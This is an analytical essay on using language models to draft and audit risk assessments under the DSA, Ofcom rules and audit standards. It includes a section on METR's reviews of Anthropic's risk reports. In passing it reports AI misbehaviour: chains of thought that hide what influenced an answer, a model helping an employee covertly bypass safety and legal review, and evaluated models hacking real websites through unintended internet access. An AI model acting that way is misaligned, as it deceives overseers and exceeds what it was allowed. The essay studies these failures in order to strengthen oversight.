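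The percentages depend heavily on the method. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, partly, it seems, because his hints were more explicit. A different way of classifying the same answers raised his overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. Some models may also have switched to the hinted option by chance, in which case they had no influence to acknowledge. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) accepts that hint tests can overstate how often models omit what influenced their answers, but argues that any notable rate of omission is still dangerous.

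Young also searched for keywords that referred to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. He suggests that the models suppress acknowledgement of the hints. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them only to select an option, so they had little reason to discuss anything else. Either way, a company that keeps the finished draft and discards the chain of thought may lose the only mention of what influenced the draft.

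A model can also start from a conclusion and work backwards to the steps in its chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model's written steps looked like a normal solution, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from 4 and produced an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead to that answer. A request to "explain why the risk of grooming is low" can lead a model to work backwards in the same way, because it supplies the conclusion.

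A model's stated reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which chains of thought tended to be faithful if the model could not do the task without them, and other research in which models kept writing long after they had reached an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links how much the written steps influence the answer to the difficulty of the task. A model that works out an accident rate from five years of records probably depends on its steps. It can rate a familiar hazard "low" without writing any steps, so the reasons it gives for a rating deserve less trust than its arithmetic.

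The problem also occurs in decisions more realistic than multiple-choice questions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents a method for finding factors that sway models' decisions on job candidates, loans and university applicants but rarely appear in the reasons the models give.

### Finding a cause by experiment

The most direct way to find out what caused an output is to change the input and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function that picks a random number. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but it could return numbers larger than "max", such as 11 when "max" was 10 and "min" was 2. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once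 in 30, which shows that the names had caused most of the errors.

A complete investigation of this kind cost about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI system predict which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. For now, a company can best test whether last year's rating produced this year's by deleting last year's rating from the prompt, running both versions 30 times and comparing the results. This test may still miss other causes, and the researchers warn that many of their explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

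### Whether a good justification is enough

An assessment record should mainly give the justification for its conclusions. Ofcom wants to know whether there is good reason to believe that grooming is rare on a service, and the computations inside a language model tell it little about that. The courts in *Allison* and *Kennedy* likewise did not try to reconstruct anyone's train of thought.

The origin of a justification does not always matter. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it explained their experiments. Similarly, if a platform has solid evidence that adults cannot contact children on its service, that evidence is no weaker because a model suggested looking for it.

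The claims in a risk assessment have to be true, but the assessment also has to be a fair search for danger. Suppose a product manager asks a model to justify a low rating, and the model lists five favourable facts, all of them accurate. A reader who checks the facts will find nothing wrong. The problem is what the list leaves out, and the best evidence of that is the prompt, because it shows that the model was asked to justify a low rating.

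It also matters when the company thought of its reasons. The assessment is supposed to guide the choice of precautions, and reasons thought of after launch cannot have done that, however good they are. Some duties also concern how the company carried out the assessment. The DSA requires the company to be diligent, and a UK platform has to record how it did the assessment.

The record therefore needs the full justification and a short, accurate history of how the organisation arrived at it, but not an account of the causes inside the model. The model's explanation is useful as a list of things to check. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, suggests that tools could display the chain of thought to help users interpret an output. But the explanation becomes the organisation's reasoning only when somebody there has checked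 and adopted it.

### What a low grooming rating rests on

A hypothetical craft-video app is open to children. Adults and children can exchange private messages if they follow each other, and the app does not suggest children's accounts as new contacts. A model drafts an entry that rates the risk of grooming as low, citing "robust moderation, proactive detection and clear community guidelines".

To trace the "low" rating, the platform has to list the claims that would need to be true for it to be right, then attach evidence, any counter-evidence, a date and an owner to each. The owner must answer questions about the claim and update it. All the figures in the table are invented.

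| Sub-claim | Evidence and date | Owner | Counter-evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults cannot easily message children they don't know | Trial with 40 pairs of test accounts, 12 February | Head of product testing | In 6 pairs, the adult reached the child through a group chat |
| The detection tool catches most grooming | The tool flagged 41 of 50 known cases, 3 March | Head of data science | The tool had itself uncovered 35 of the 50 |
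| Moderators act quickly on reports | Median response of five hours, January to March | Head of moderation | One report in ten waited over three days, and children seldom report |
| Offenders cannot return after a ban | None | Nobody | Moderators remember repeat offenders, but nobody has counted them |
| The guidelines deter offenders | The guidelines exist | Policy manager | Nobody has tested whether they change behaviour |

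The 82% detection figure looks good partly because it includes 35 cases that the tool itself had originally found and was always likely to flag. Users or the police brought the other 15 to light, and the tool flagged only 6 of those (40%). Neither figure includes cases that nobody has discovered. A model with access to the case files could do this calculation in seconds, but readers couldn't tell from the draft's phrase "proactive detection" that it was needed.

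"Robust moderation" has some support, though the median response time doesn't show how slow the slowest responses were. The only support for "clear community guidelines" is the guidelines themselves, which don't show whether offenders follow them. The model's sentence doesn't mention the return of banned offenders, which is in the table only because someone asked what a low rating would require.

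Even if all five claims in the table were true, they would not be enough to support the rating, because they would show only that the safeguards work. The platform would also need to estimate how many people attempt grooming on the app, perhaps from a random sample of conversations that trained staff review under strict privacy rules. On the present evidence, it should choose a higher rating, and it should close the group-chat route whatever rating it chooses.

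### Assurance cases

The grooming table is a simple form of an assurance case, a structured argument that links a main claim through smaller claims to evidence. Engineers use assurance cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and call them safety cases when the main claim is that something is safe. They often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the evidence at the bottom, and on each branch the reason the lower claims are supposed to support the one above. The grooming table lacked such a reason between its five claims and the word "low".

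The FRC uses a similar structure for a hypothetical tool that picks out risky contracts for auditors to test. Confidence in the selection depends on whether the tool's warning signs indicate risk, whether it weights them sensibly, whether it reads the contracts accurately and where it sets the cut-off score. The audit firm can support each part with different evidence, for example by consulting specialists about the warning signs and testing how accurately the tool reads sample contracts. If a test shows that the tool misreads contracts from one industry, the firm knows which part of its argument has failed.

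An assurance case can be empty paperwork. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that its writers had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A language model could make such paperwork easier to produce, by filling every box in the tree with a plausible sentence within minutes.

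Each line of reasoning must end in evidence that exists independently of the draft and that a reader can open, such as a test result, a set of complaints or a dated photograph of a ladder. The FRC describes a tool that divides board minutes into numbered segments before a model summarises them, so that each part of the summary can cite the segment it is based on. A platform could number its complaints and test runs in the same way. A citation shows only that the passage exists, so somebody still has to read it and decide whether it supports the claim.

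For a worn stepladder, the note "Inspected 3 March, hinge loose, ladder scrapped" already contains the claim, evidence and action, so a tree diagram would add nothing.

### What belongs in a drafting log

An assurance case sets out the justification, while a drafting log should record the prompts, source files, model version, outputs and human edits that produced the document. The closest official guidance is the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), which is written for auditors and is not prescriptive. Where an AI tool performs part of the audit itself, the guidance suggests recording the tool's version, any configuration, the data or prompts the team entered and how the team used the results.

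The FRC expects less documentation for other tools, including those that write first drafts of working papers. They may need no record if an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the audit report without one. Auditors can also record less if they check all of a tool's output against the sources it cites. For risk assessment, this suggests a firm needs hardly any log when a model only tidies a supervisor's notes. When the model proposes the hazards and ratings, it is doing part of the assessment, so the firm should keep everything listed in this table.

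| Item in the log | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model, version and settings | Which system produced the text, and whether the firm had approved it for this use | Whether the system was any good at the task |
| Prompts, including standing instructions | Which facts the firm supplied, and whether it asked for a particular answer | Whether the facts were true |
| Sources retrieved | Which documents the model had available | Whether the draft reflects them |
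| Outputs | Which hazards, ratings and reasons came from the model | What caused them |
| Human edits, with names and times | What people changed | Whether they thought about the parts they left alone |
| Rejected hazards, with reasons | That somebody considered a danger and dismissed it | Whether the reason was good |
| Approver and date | Who took responsibility, and for which version | How well that person understood it |

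Standing instructions, which a company or software vendor writes once and the tool adds to every request, are easy to forget. Karvonen and colleagues investigated a case in which a model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight, and traced this to a standing instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". A log of only the employee's request would have omitted the likely cause.

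A list of retrieved sources is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model can depart from a document it has been given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on one class of difficult sources. In 65.1% of cases, a Claude Sonnet model's chain of thought contained arguments against the source, often calling it misinformation, and the model then departed from it. When GPT-4o departed from a source, its reasoning usually didn't mention the departure. These results are a good reason to compare important statements with the source itself, though they are not error rates for ordinary business documents.

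Models may also follow sources they should doubt. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models relied more on sources that sounded methodical, and statistically impossible figures made almost no difference. Turning on chain-of-thought reasoning did not fix this. A consultant's report with a long methods section and a 130% chance of fire could therefore be used to support a rating, even if the log cites the report accurately.

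When an AI agent does the work in many steps, the log should include the intermediate outputs. The FRC warns that the model coordinating such a system may invent a conclusion and attribute it to another component. A reviewer could not detect this without the component's actual output.

Rejected hazards are the item that companies are most likely to throw away. Auditors need not keep superseded drafts or notes of preliminary thinking, but they must record how they resolved an inconsistency. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 230* (2013), an older edition, adds that this requirement does not oblige them to keep incorrect documents. Similarly, if the model's first draft for the craft-video app included "adults may reach children through group chats" and an employee deleted that line, the platform could discard the draft as long as it kept the hazard, the employee's name and the reason. If the reason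 was "Removed because group chats are limited to mutual followers", someone could test it, and the trial with 40 pairs of accounts would have shown that it was wrong.

### Why a rerun may give a different draft

A company that keeps only the prompt to save storage often can't regenerate the same draft later, because the software that runs a language model usually picks each token partly at random. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, makes the output more stable, but hosted models can still vary slightly from run to run.

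The model may also have changed. Vendors update and retire models, and the FRC notes that some tools change continuously without identifiable version numbers. Any web pages the tool searched may have moved, and somebody may have edited any company files it searched.

If each of the 18 ratings in an illegal content assessment has a 95% chance of coming out the same when the model is run again, independently of the others, the chance that all 18 match is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the company tampered with its record, and the company has to keep the original output if it wants to prove what the model wrote.

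Reruns are more useful for testing how firm a rating is. If 30 runs produce "low" 29 times, the draft's "low" was not a fluke. If they produce "low" 17 times and "medium" 13 times, the rating was a close call that a single draft would not reveal, and a person should look at the evidence again. But runs can agree and still be wrong, as when Gemma gave the same kind of wrong answer about the random numbers in 26 of 30 runs.

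### What logging costs

An agent that makes 500 calls to a model, with ten pages of text in each, generates a 5,000-page log for one assessment. The 104 records that Ofcom collected in the first year came to just over 10,000 pages in total. A long log is cheap to store but hard to search, and the FRC warns that over-documentation can take time away from work that would do more for quality. A sensible compromise is to keep the raw log unchanged and index only the parts behind significant conclusions, so that a reader can get from a rating of "low" to the detection test in two or three steps.

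Confidentiality is a harder problem because the log for a grooming assessment could contain children's private messages, the names of suspects and a precise account of how to get past the detection tool. Copying this into a second system creates a new risk to the people the assessment is supposed to protect. The platform can reduce that risk by keeping each file in a restricted system and logging only a reference number and a digital fingerprint, which would reveal any later change to the file. It must then make sure routine deletion does not destroy the original while the record still relies on it.

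Platforms may cut confidential information from the DSA reports they publish, but they must send the complete versions to the authorities. The European Commission expects a specific justification for each redaction and does not accept generic claims of confidentiality. Whether an authority can also demand the drafting log depends on its powers to obtain information.

Logging can also change what people write. Staff who expect an inspector or a claimant's lawyer to read their prompts may fill them with phrases such as "please identify all risks fully and honestly" and settle the rating by phone. Worse, they may stop asking the model awkward questions, perhaps on the advice of a cautious lawyer. If a manager asks for the ten most likely ways a child could come to harm on the app, and the company fixes only six, the log is evidence that the company knew about the other four.

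That advice is usually bad even from a selfish point of view. As London Underground found, not having looked for a danger is a poor defence if a proper assessment would have revealed it. But companies still have an incentive to follow the advice, especially when rejected hazards are logged without a reason. A company can weaken that incentive by making the reason a required field and by not punishing staff who raise hazards that turn out to be minor. Regulators could help by treating a candid list of rejected hazards as a sign of a serious assessment, and by worrying more about a log in which nobody ever disagreed with the model or found an awkward fact.

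## Independent audit of an assessment

A company that keeps a drafting log also chooses what goes into it, so an outsider has to test the log before anyone can rely on it. In the EU, Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they have met their duties, including the Article 34 duty to assess systemic risks. UK law does not require such an audit for employers or online platforms.

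### What the auditor has to do

The platform must give its auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor needs expertise in risk management and must have no conflict of interest. It cannot have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to do so in the 12 months after. A consultancy that supplied the prompts or templates for a machine-drafted assessment would presumably have to wait a year before auditing that platform. An auditor also cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

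The Commission set out the audit method in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436. Before giving an opinion, the auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor examines the platform's internal controls, which are the procedures meant to prevent or catch mistakes. When a model writes the draft, the most important control is usually a specialist's review. An auditor could test this review by taking ten statements the specialist approved and asking what the specialist checked them against.

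The auditor also uses analytical procedures, which compare figures that should be consistent with each other. If a marketplace removed half as many unsafe chargers as last year while customs officers seized twice as many, the difference needs an explanation. Where reasonable doubts remain, the auditor should carry out tests, which can include experiments on the platform's algorithms. It might set up test accounts for an adult and a child and try to message the child's account from the adult's, or give a recommender chosen inputs and record what it promotes.

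For the risk assessment, the auditor has to examine how the platform identified its risks, how it judged their probability and severity, which sources it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the people most affected. The regulation doesn't mention language models, but an auditor can hardly answer these questions without finding out what the model did.

The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives one of three overall opinions. "Positive" means the platform complied, "positive with comments" means it complied but the auditor recommends improvements, and "negative" means it did not comply. A negative conclusion on any single duty makes the whole opinion negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the measures, or why it won't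 and what it will do instead.

### Grading the evidence

Accountants have thought about evidence for longer than platform auditors have. International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), written for audits of financial statements, requires auditors to consider whether evidence is relevant and reliable. The board that sets the standard proposed a revision in 2022 and later made it part of a wider project on evidence and responses to risk. The existing standard appears to remain in force.

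The relevance of audit evidence depends partly on the direction of the test. An auditor who wants to know whether a company has invented some of its debts can pick debts from the accounts and look for the invoices. To find debts the company has left out, the auditor has to start from evidence outside the accounts, such as unpaid invoices or later payments, and check whether the accounts include those debts. The same applies to a list of hazards. An auditor who picks 20 hazards from a model's draft and verifies every one still hasn't tested whether the draft left any out. To look for omissions, the auditor has to start from complaints, accident records or a visit and check whether each danger found there appears in the draft.

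The reliability of evidence depends on its source and how the auditor obtained it. Under ISA 500, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from an independent source outside the company, is documentary rather than oral, is an original rather than a copy, and is obtained directly by the auditor rather than inferred. The company's own records are more reliable when it has good controls over them. The table applies these criteria to a hypothetical marketplace's statement that it "promptly removes unsafe chargers".

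| Evidence | What it is relevant to | How reliable it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A paragraph in the assessment describing the removal process | How the process is supposed to work | Weak, because it is part of what the auditor is testing |
| The head of moderation's answer in an interview | How staff understand the process | Weak on its own |
| A model's summary of the removal records | How fast staff removed the chargers they found | No better than the records, and possibly worse |
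| The original records, which the auditor extracts | The same | Better, if the platform controls who can change them |
| Laboratory tests of chargers that the auditor buys | Unsafe chargers that the platform missed | Strong for the products tested |

Only the last row could have revealed the main problem with Temu's assessment, and it is also the only row in which a language model can't do most of the work.

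Another standard, ISAE 3000, covers assurance about subjects other than past financial results, and several large accountancy firms have used it for DSA audits. It requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The word "diligently" in Article 34 is rather vague as a criterion, because two competent auditors could read the same assessment and disagree about whether it was done diligently. An auditor therefore has to turn it into narrower questions, such as whether the platform had evidence for each low rating before it chose the rating. ISAE 3000 also allows "limited" assurance, in which the practitioner does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a problem, but the DSA requires the fuller kind.

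### How much testing is enough

Auditors use a simple model to decide how hard to look:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion because no one caught a serious error. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it. The Delegated Regulation requires an analysis of inherent, control and detection risks but sets no figures for them.

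Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. The service is complicated, so the inherent risk is 0.8, and the platform's reviewers catch half of the serious errors, so the control risk is 0.5. The highest acceptable detection risk is 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If the platform then adopts machine drafting and nobody checks the drafts, the control risk rises to 1 and the acceptable detection risk falls to 6.25%, so the auditor has to test more. These figures are illustrative, and in practice auditors often work with ratings such as "high" and "low".

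The extra work depends on what the auditor is looking for. Suppose the auditor checks a random sample and wants to notice if 5% of the statements in an assessment are wrong. The chance of drawing *n* statements without a wrong one is about 0.95 to the power *n*, which falls below 12.5% at 41 statements and below 6.25% at 55. That is only about a third more sampling, but it assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong statement it draws. If it recognises only 60% of them, the required samples rise to 69 and 92 statements.

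Machine drafting doesn't have to raise control risk. A platform that puts the time it saves into expert review could bring control risk below 0.5, and the auditor could reasonably do less work. But the auditor would need more than the reviewers' signatures. They would need evidence that the reviewers catch errors, such as their results on errors planted in the drafts.

### The 2026 audits and risk reports

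*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the main themes of the year's documents on 1 December 2026, before all of them were public. The clearest disagreement between a platform and its auditor concerned Pornhub, which again refused to verify the age of every visitor. Pornhub argued that verification would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

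FTI's conclusion shows that an auditor will sometimes reject a client's argument, not merely check that the client has one. The repetition is less encouraging, because it shows that a platform can receive the same negative opinion a year later. The DSA allows the platform to answer the opinion with a justification, and only the regulator can compel it to change.

Generative AI appears throughout the 2026 assessments as a source of risk. AliExpress reported that fake reviews had become harder to tell from real ones. This also matters to auditors, because customer reviews are one of the few sources of evidence that a marketplace doesn't write itself. AliExpress avoided a fine in 2025, but the Commission has since fined it €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

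By its own count, TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it was unclear whether this covered all the synthetic content on the platform. An auditor would need the total number of synthetic videos, or an estimate from a random sample, to judge whether the labelling works.

In its risk assessment, X acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" easier to produce, but treated this mostly as a problem of images made elsewhere. At the time, the company was under investigation over sexual images that its own chatbot, Grok, may have generated. Checking each sentence in the assessment would not reveal this weakness, so the auditor also has to ask which of X's own features the section leaves out.

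Apparently no platform has disclosed that a language model wrote its 2026 assessment, and no auditor has reported on the question. This is weak evidence that no language model wrote one. Meta has publicly described how AI prefills its internal risk documents, and neither Article 34 nor Article 37 expressly requires a company to state who or what drafted the text. An auditor who describes the platform's method in its report could easily include a sentence on who or what drafted the assessment.

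Scott and Jahangir used AI themselves to review the documents. Their tool connects an assistant to a searchable library of the reports and gives page references, but the search matches exact words, so it can miss relevant passages that use different terms. An auditor who searched a platform's files for "grooming" this way could miss a moderator's note about an adult who "keeps adding kids from the craft group".

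### What audit regulators say about AI

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on AI in audits in 2025, which dealt mainly with documentation and gave a worked example of an AI tool. Its 2026 guidance covers generative and agentic AI, and the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The 2026 guidance is written for technical teams at audit firms. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) advises auditors to start with the examples because the document takes time to absorb. Both sets of guidance concern financial audits, but most of their reasoning applies to any audit that uses a model.

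The FRC distinguishes three ways a tool can damage an audit. The output may be deficient, with invented facts, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning or inconsistencies. People may also misuse a sound output. In one example, a tool searches a set of contracts for leases and summarises what it finds, but the auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts and never looks for other obligations. Finally, the firm's method may be wrong even if everybody follows it. A model can read every contract instead of a sample of 60, but its finding on any one contract may be less conclusive than a person's, and a firm that treats the two as equal will overstate what it knows.

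Another of the FRC's examples fits risk assessment closely. An auditor asks a tool to compare each of a company's controls with set criteria and then combine the results. The auditor doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses the controls share, so the overall verdict may be too favourable. A platform's age checks and grooming detector can each look adequate even though both depend on the age a child typed in when opening the account.

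The FRC expects firms to certify each tool for a particular use, because a model that summarises board minutes well may be poor at finding contradictions in them. Central testing gives less confidence when staff write their own prompts, so their work then needs closer review. Under the guidance, a firm may accept a higher chance that an AI procedure will fail if the procedure would reduce audit risk much more than the alternatives when it works. That is sensible, provided the firm measures how often the procedure fails. In June 2025 the FRC reported that the largest UK firms were not formally monitoring how such tools affected the quality of their audits.

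In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its staff reported in July 2024 that audit firms were using generative AI mostly for administration and research, and still held people responsible for the work. For financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB's amended evidence standard requires auditors who receive electronic information that the company got from an outside source to consider whether the company changed it. An auditor who applied this rule by analogy to a platform's risk assessment would ask for users' original complaints, because they come from outside the platform and a model's summary changes them.

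### When the auditor also uses a model

An auditor has good reason to use a language model to check a machine-drafted assessment, because the model can compare 100 pages with thousands of source documents, which no affordable human team could do. But the auditor's model may have been trained on much of the same text as the model that wrote the draft, so it may fail to flag what the draft left out.

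This problem does not show up in the audit risk calculation. Detection risk should be the chance of missing an error that has already got past the platform's own checks. An audit firm that tests its tool on a general collection of errors instead measures the chance of missing errors in general. Suppose the tool misses 12.5% of that collection, and the platform's checks miss half of it. In the worst case, the platform's checks also miss every error the tool misses. The tool then misses 25% of the errors that get past the platform, and audit risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10%, which is double the target. The audit firm would not notice, because the tool would have passed its test.

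The FRC recommends having one model review another's work, since different models can have different capabilities and biases. It says the same model can also usefully review an output if prompted with different priorities. Model review probably works for errors in reasoning, such as stating the wrong failure direction for a valve, but it helps less with facts missing from the documents both models read.

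Giving the auditor's model different evidence is more useful than switching to a different model. Like a human reviewer, the model can list the risks from raw complaints and test results before it sees the platform's assessment. The auditor can also test the model on real errors that reviewers at first missed in earlier drafts. People still have to carry out some tests themselves, such as buying a charger or opening a test account.

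### Developers that assess their own models

The drafter, checker and subject of an assessment overlap most at companies that develop AI. These companies assess whether their own models could cause a catastrophe, and the staff who write the assessments use the same models every day.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that explains why they consider its risks acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. They must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already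 shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. This testing falls short of an Article 37 audit because evaluators can test a model thoroughly without checking whether the developer's report on it is fair.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance about it. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code does not appear to address machine drafting. If the team that owns a risk uses a model to write the assessment, and the assurance team uses the same model to check it, the two jobs are formally separate but rely largely on the same model's judgment.

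Anthropic has disclosed more than most about a model's part in such work. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. Mythos 5 was one of the two main models assessed in the draft, and its review began with a disclosure of this conflict of interest. The review took 24 minutes.

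The review called the draft candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain material out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also removed every detail of an incident that the review considered among the most informative about the model's behaviour, although it could have published a less specific version. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair but published the report anyway, writing that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail.

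The model could make these useful criticisms because it could compare the draft with the company's records. It could not have known about the incident from the draft alone. But the review is poor evidence for the report's reassuring conclusion, because if Mythos 5 had a hidden tendency to play down dangers in Claude models, that tendency would bias the review. An auditor should therefore give more weight to the review's criticisms than to its praise, though a reviewer could include a few minor criticisms to gain trust.

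Anthropic disclosed a review, but this does not show how much of the report Claude wrote. No developer appears to have published how much of its own risk reports a model wrote.

Models also help produce the evidence. For eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search what the contractors had written. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

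An auditor would also want to know whether Sonnet 5 failed to flag any dangerous exchanges. Planting known dangerous exchanges, as a company can plant errors to test its reviewers, would work better than reading a random sample of the unflagged ones. If one exchange in a million were dangerous, there would be 133 of them, and somebody would need to read about three million exchanges to have a 95% chance of finding even one. The flagged safeguard tests suggest that Sonnet 5 could recognise such material, but nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing how many tests it missed.

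### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a US nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI models, has reviewed parts of both risk reports that Anthropic published in 2026. These reviews are probably the closest public example of an outsider testing a developer's assessment, though they are not audits in the legal sense.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would automate research and development as very low. Most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model, so the rating relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that survey. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees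 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, even though a 40% risk is far from "very low".

The survey's introduction also described it as a means of ruling the capability "out or in", and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Five employees first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) called this a significant fault in how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR removed the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

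METR still agreed with the rating, because it had run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It therefore graded each claim separately on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether it believed the claim. This is good practice for any audit, because it lets the auditor report that a company was right but hadn't shown it.

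METR had not examined the sections on chemical and biological weapons, though a reader who saw that it had "reviewed the risk report" could easily have assumed it had. Anthropic later found a serious error in those sections. The February report had left out the contractor platforms. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low instead of very low.

The October review dealt with misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating for this risk from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

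This reason gets weaker with every new model. Anthropic's argument also partly depends on it, since its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company admits several later claims would fail without this one. The METR reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

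That second criticism is more damaging, because readers learn very little from an assessment that would have produced the same rating in a dangerous year as in a safe one. The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. One public example showed the same weakness. According to thezvi, models in one set of evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only in a later search prompted by events at OpenAI.

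Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much fuller access for its next review, which covered automated research and was published on 5 November as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

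Greater access gave METR better evidence but left the public with a less detailed account of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and listed what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. But nobody outside the two organisations can check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions.

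### Whether the reviewer is independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. METR refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time.

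Payment by the company under review cannot by itself disqualify an auditor, because Article 37 requires platforms to pay their auditors. METR's published criticisms are hard to reconcile with the idea that it is merely a friend doing a favour, and Gyges goes much too far in calling the comparison with a bank supervisor a "malicious lie". But the point about authority is right. A platform cannot lawfully skip its DSA audit after a bad year. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, can request an external review of the risk report but had not done so when the August report came out.

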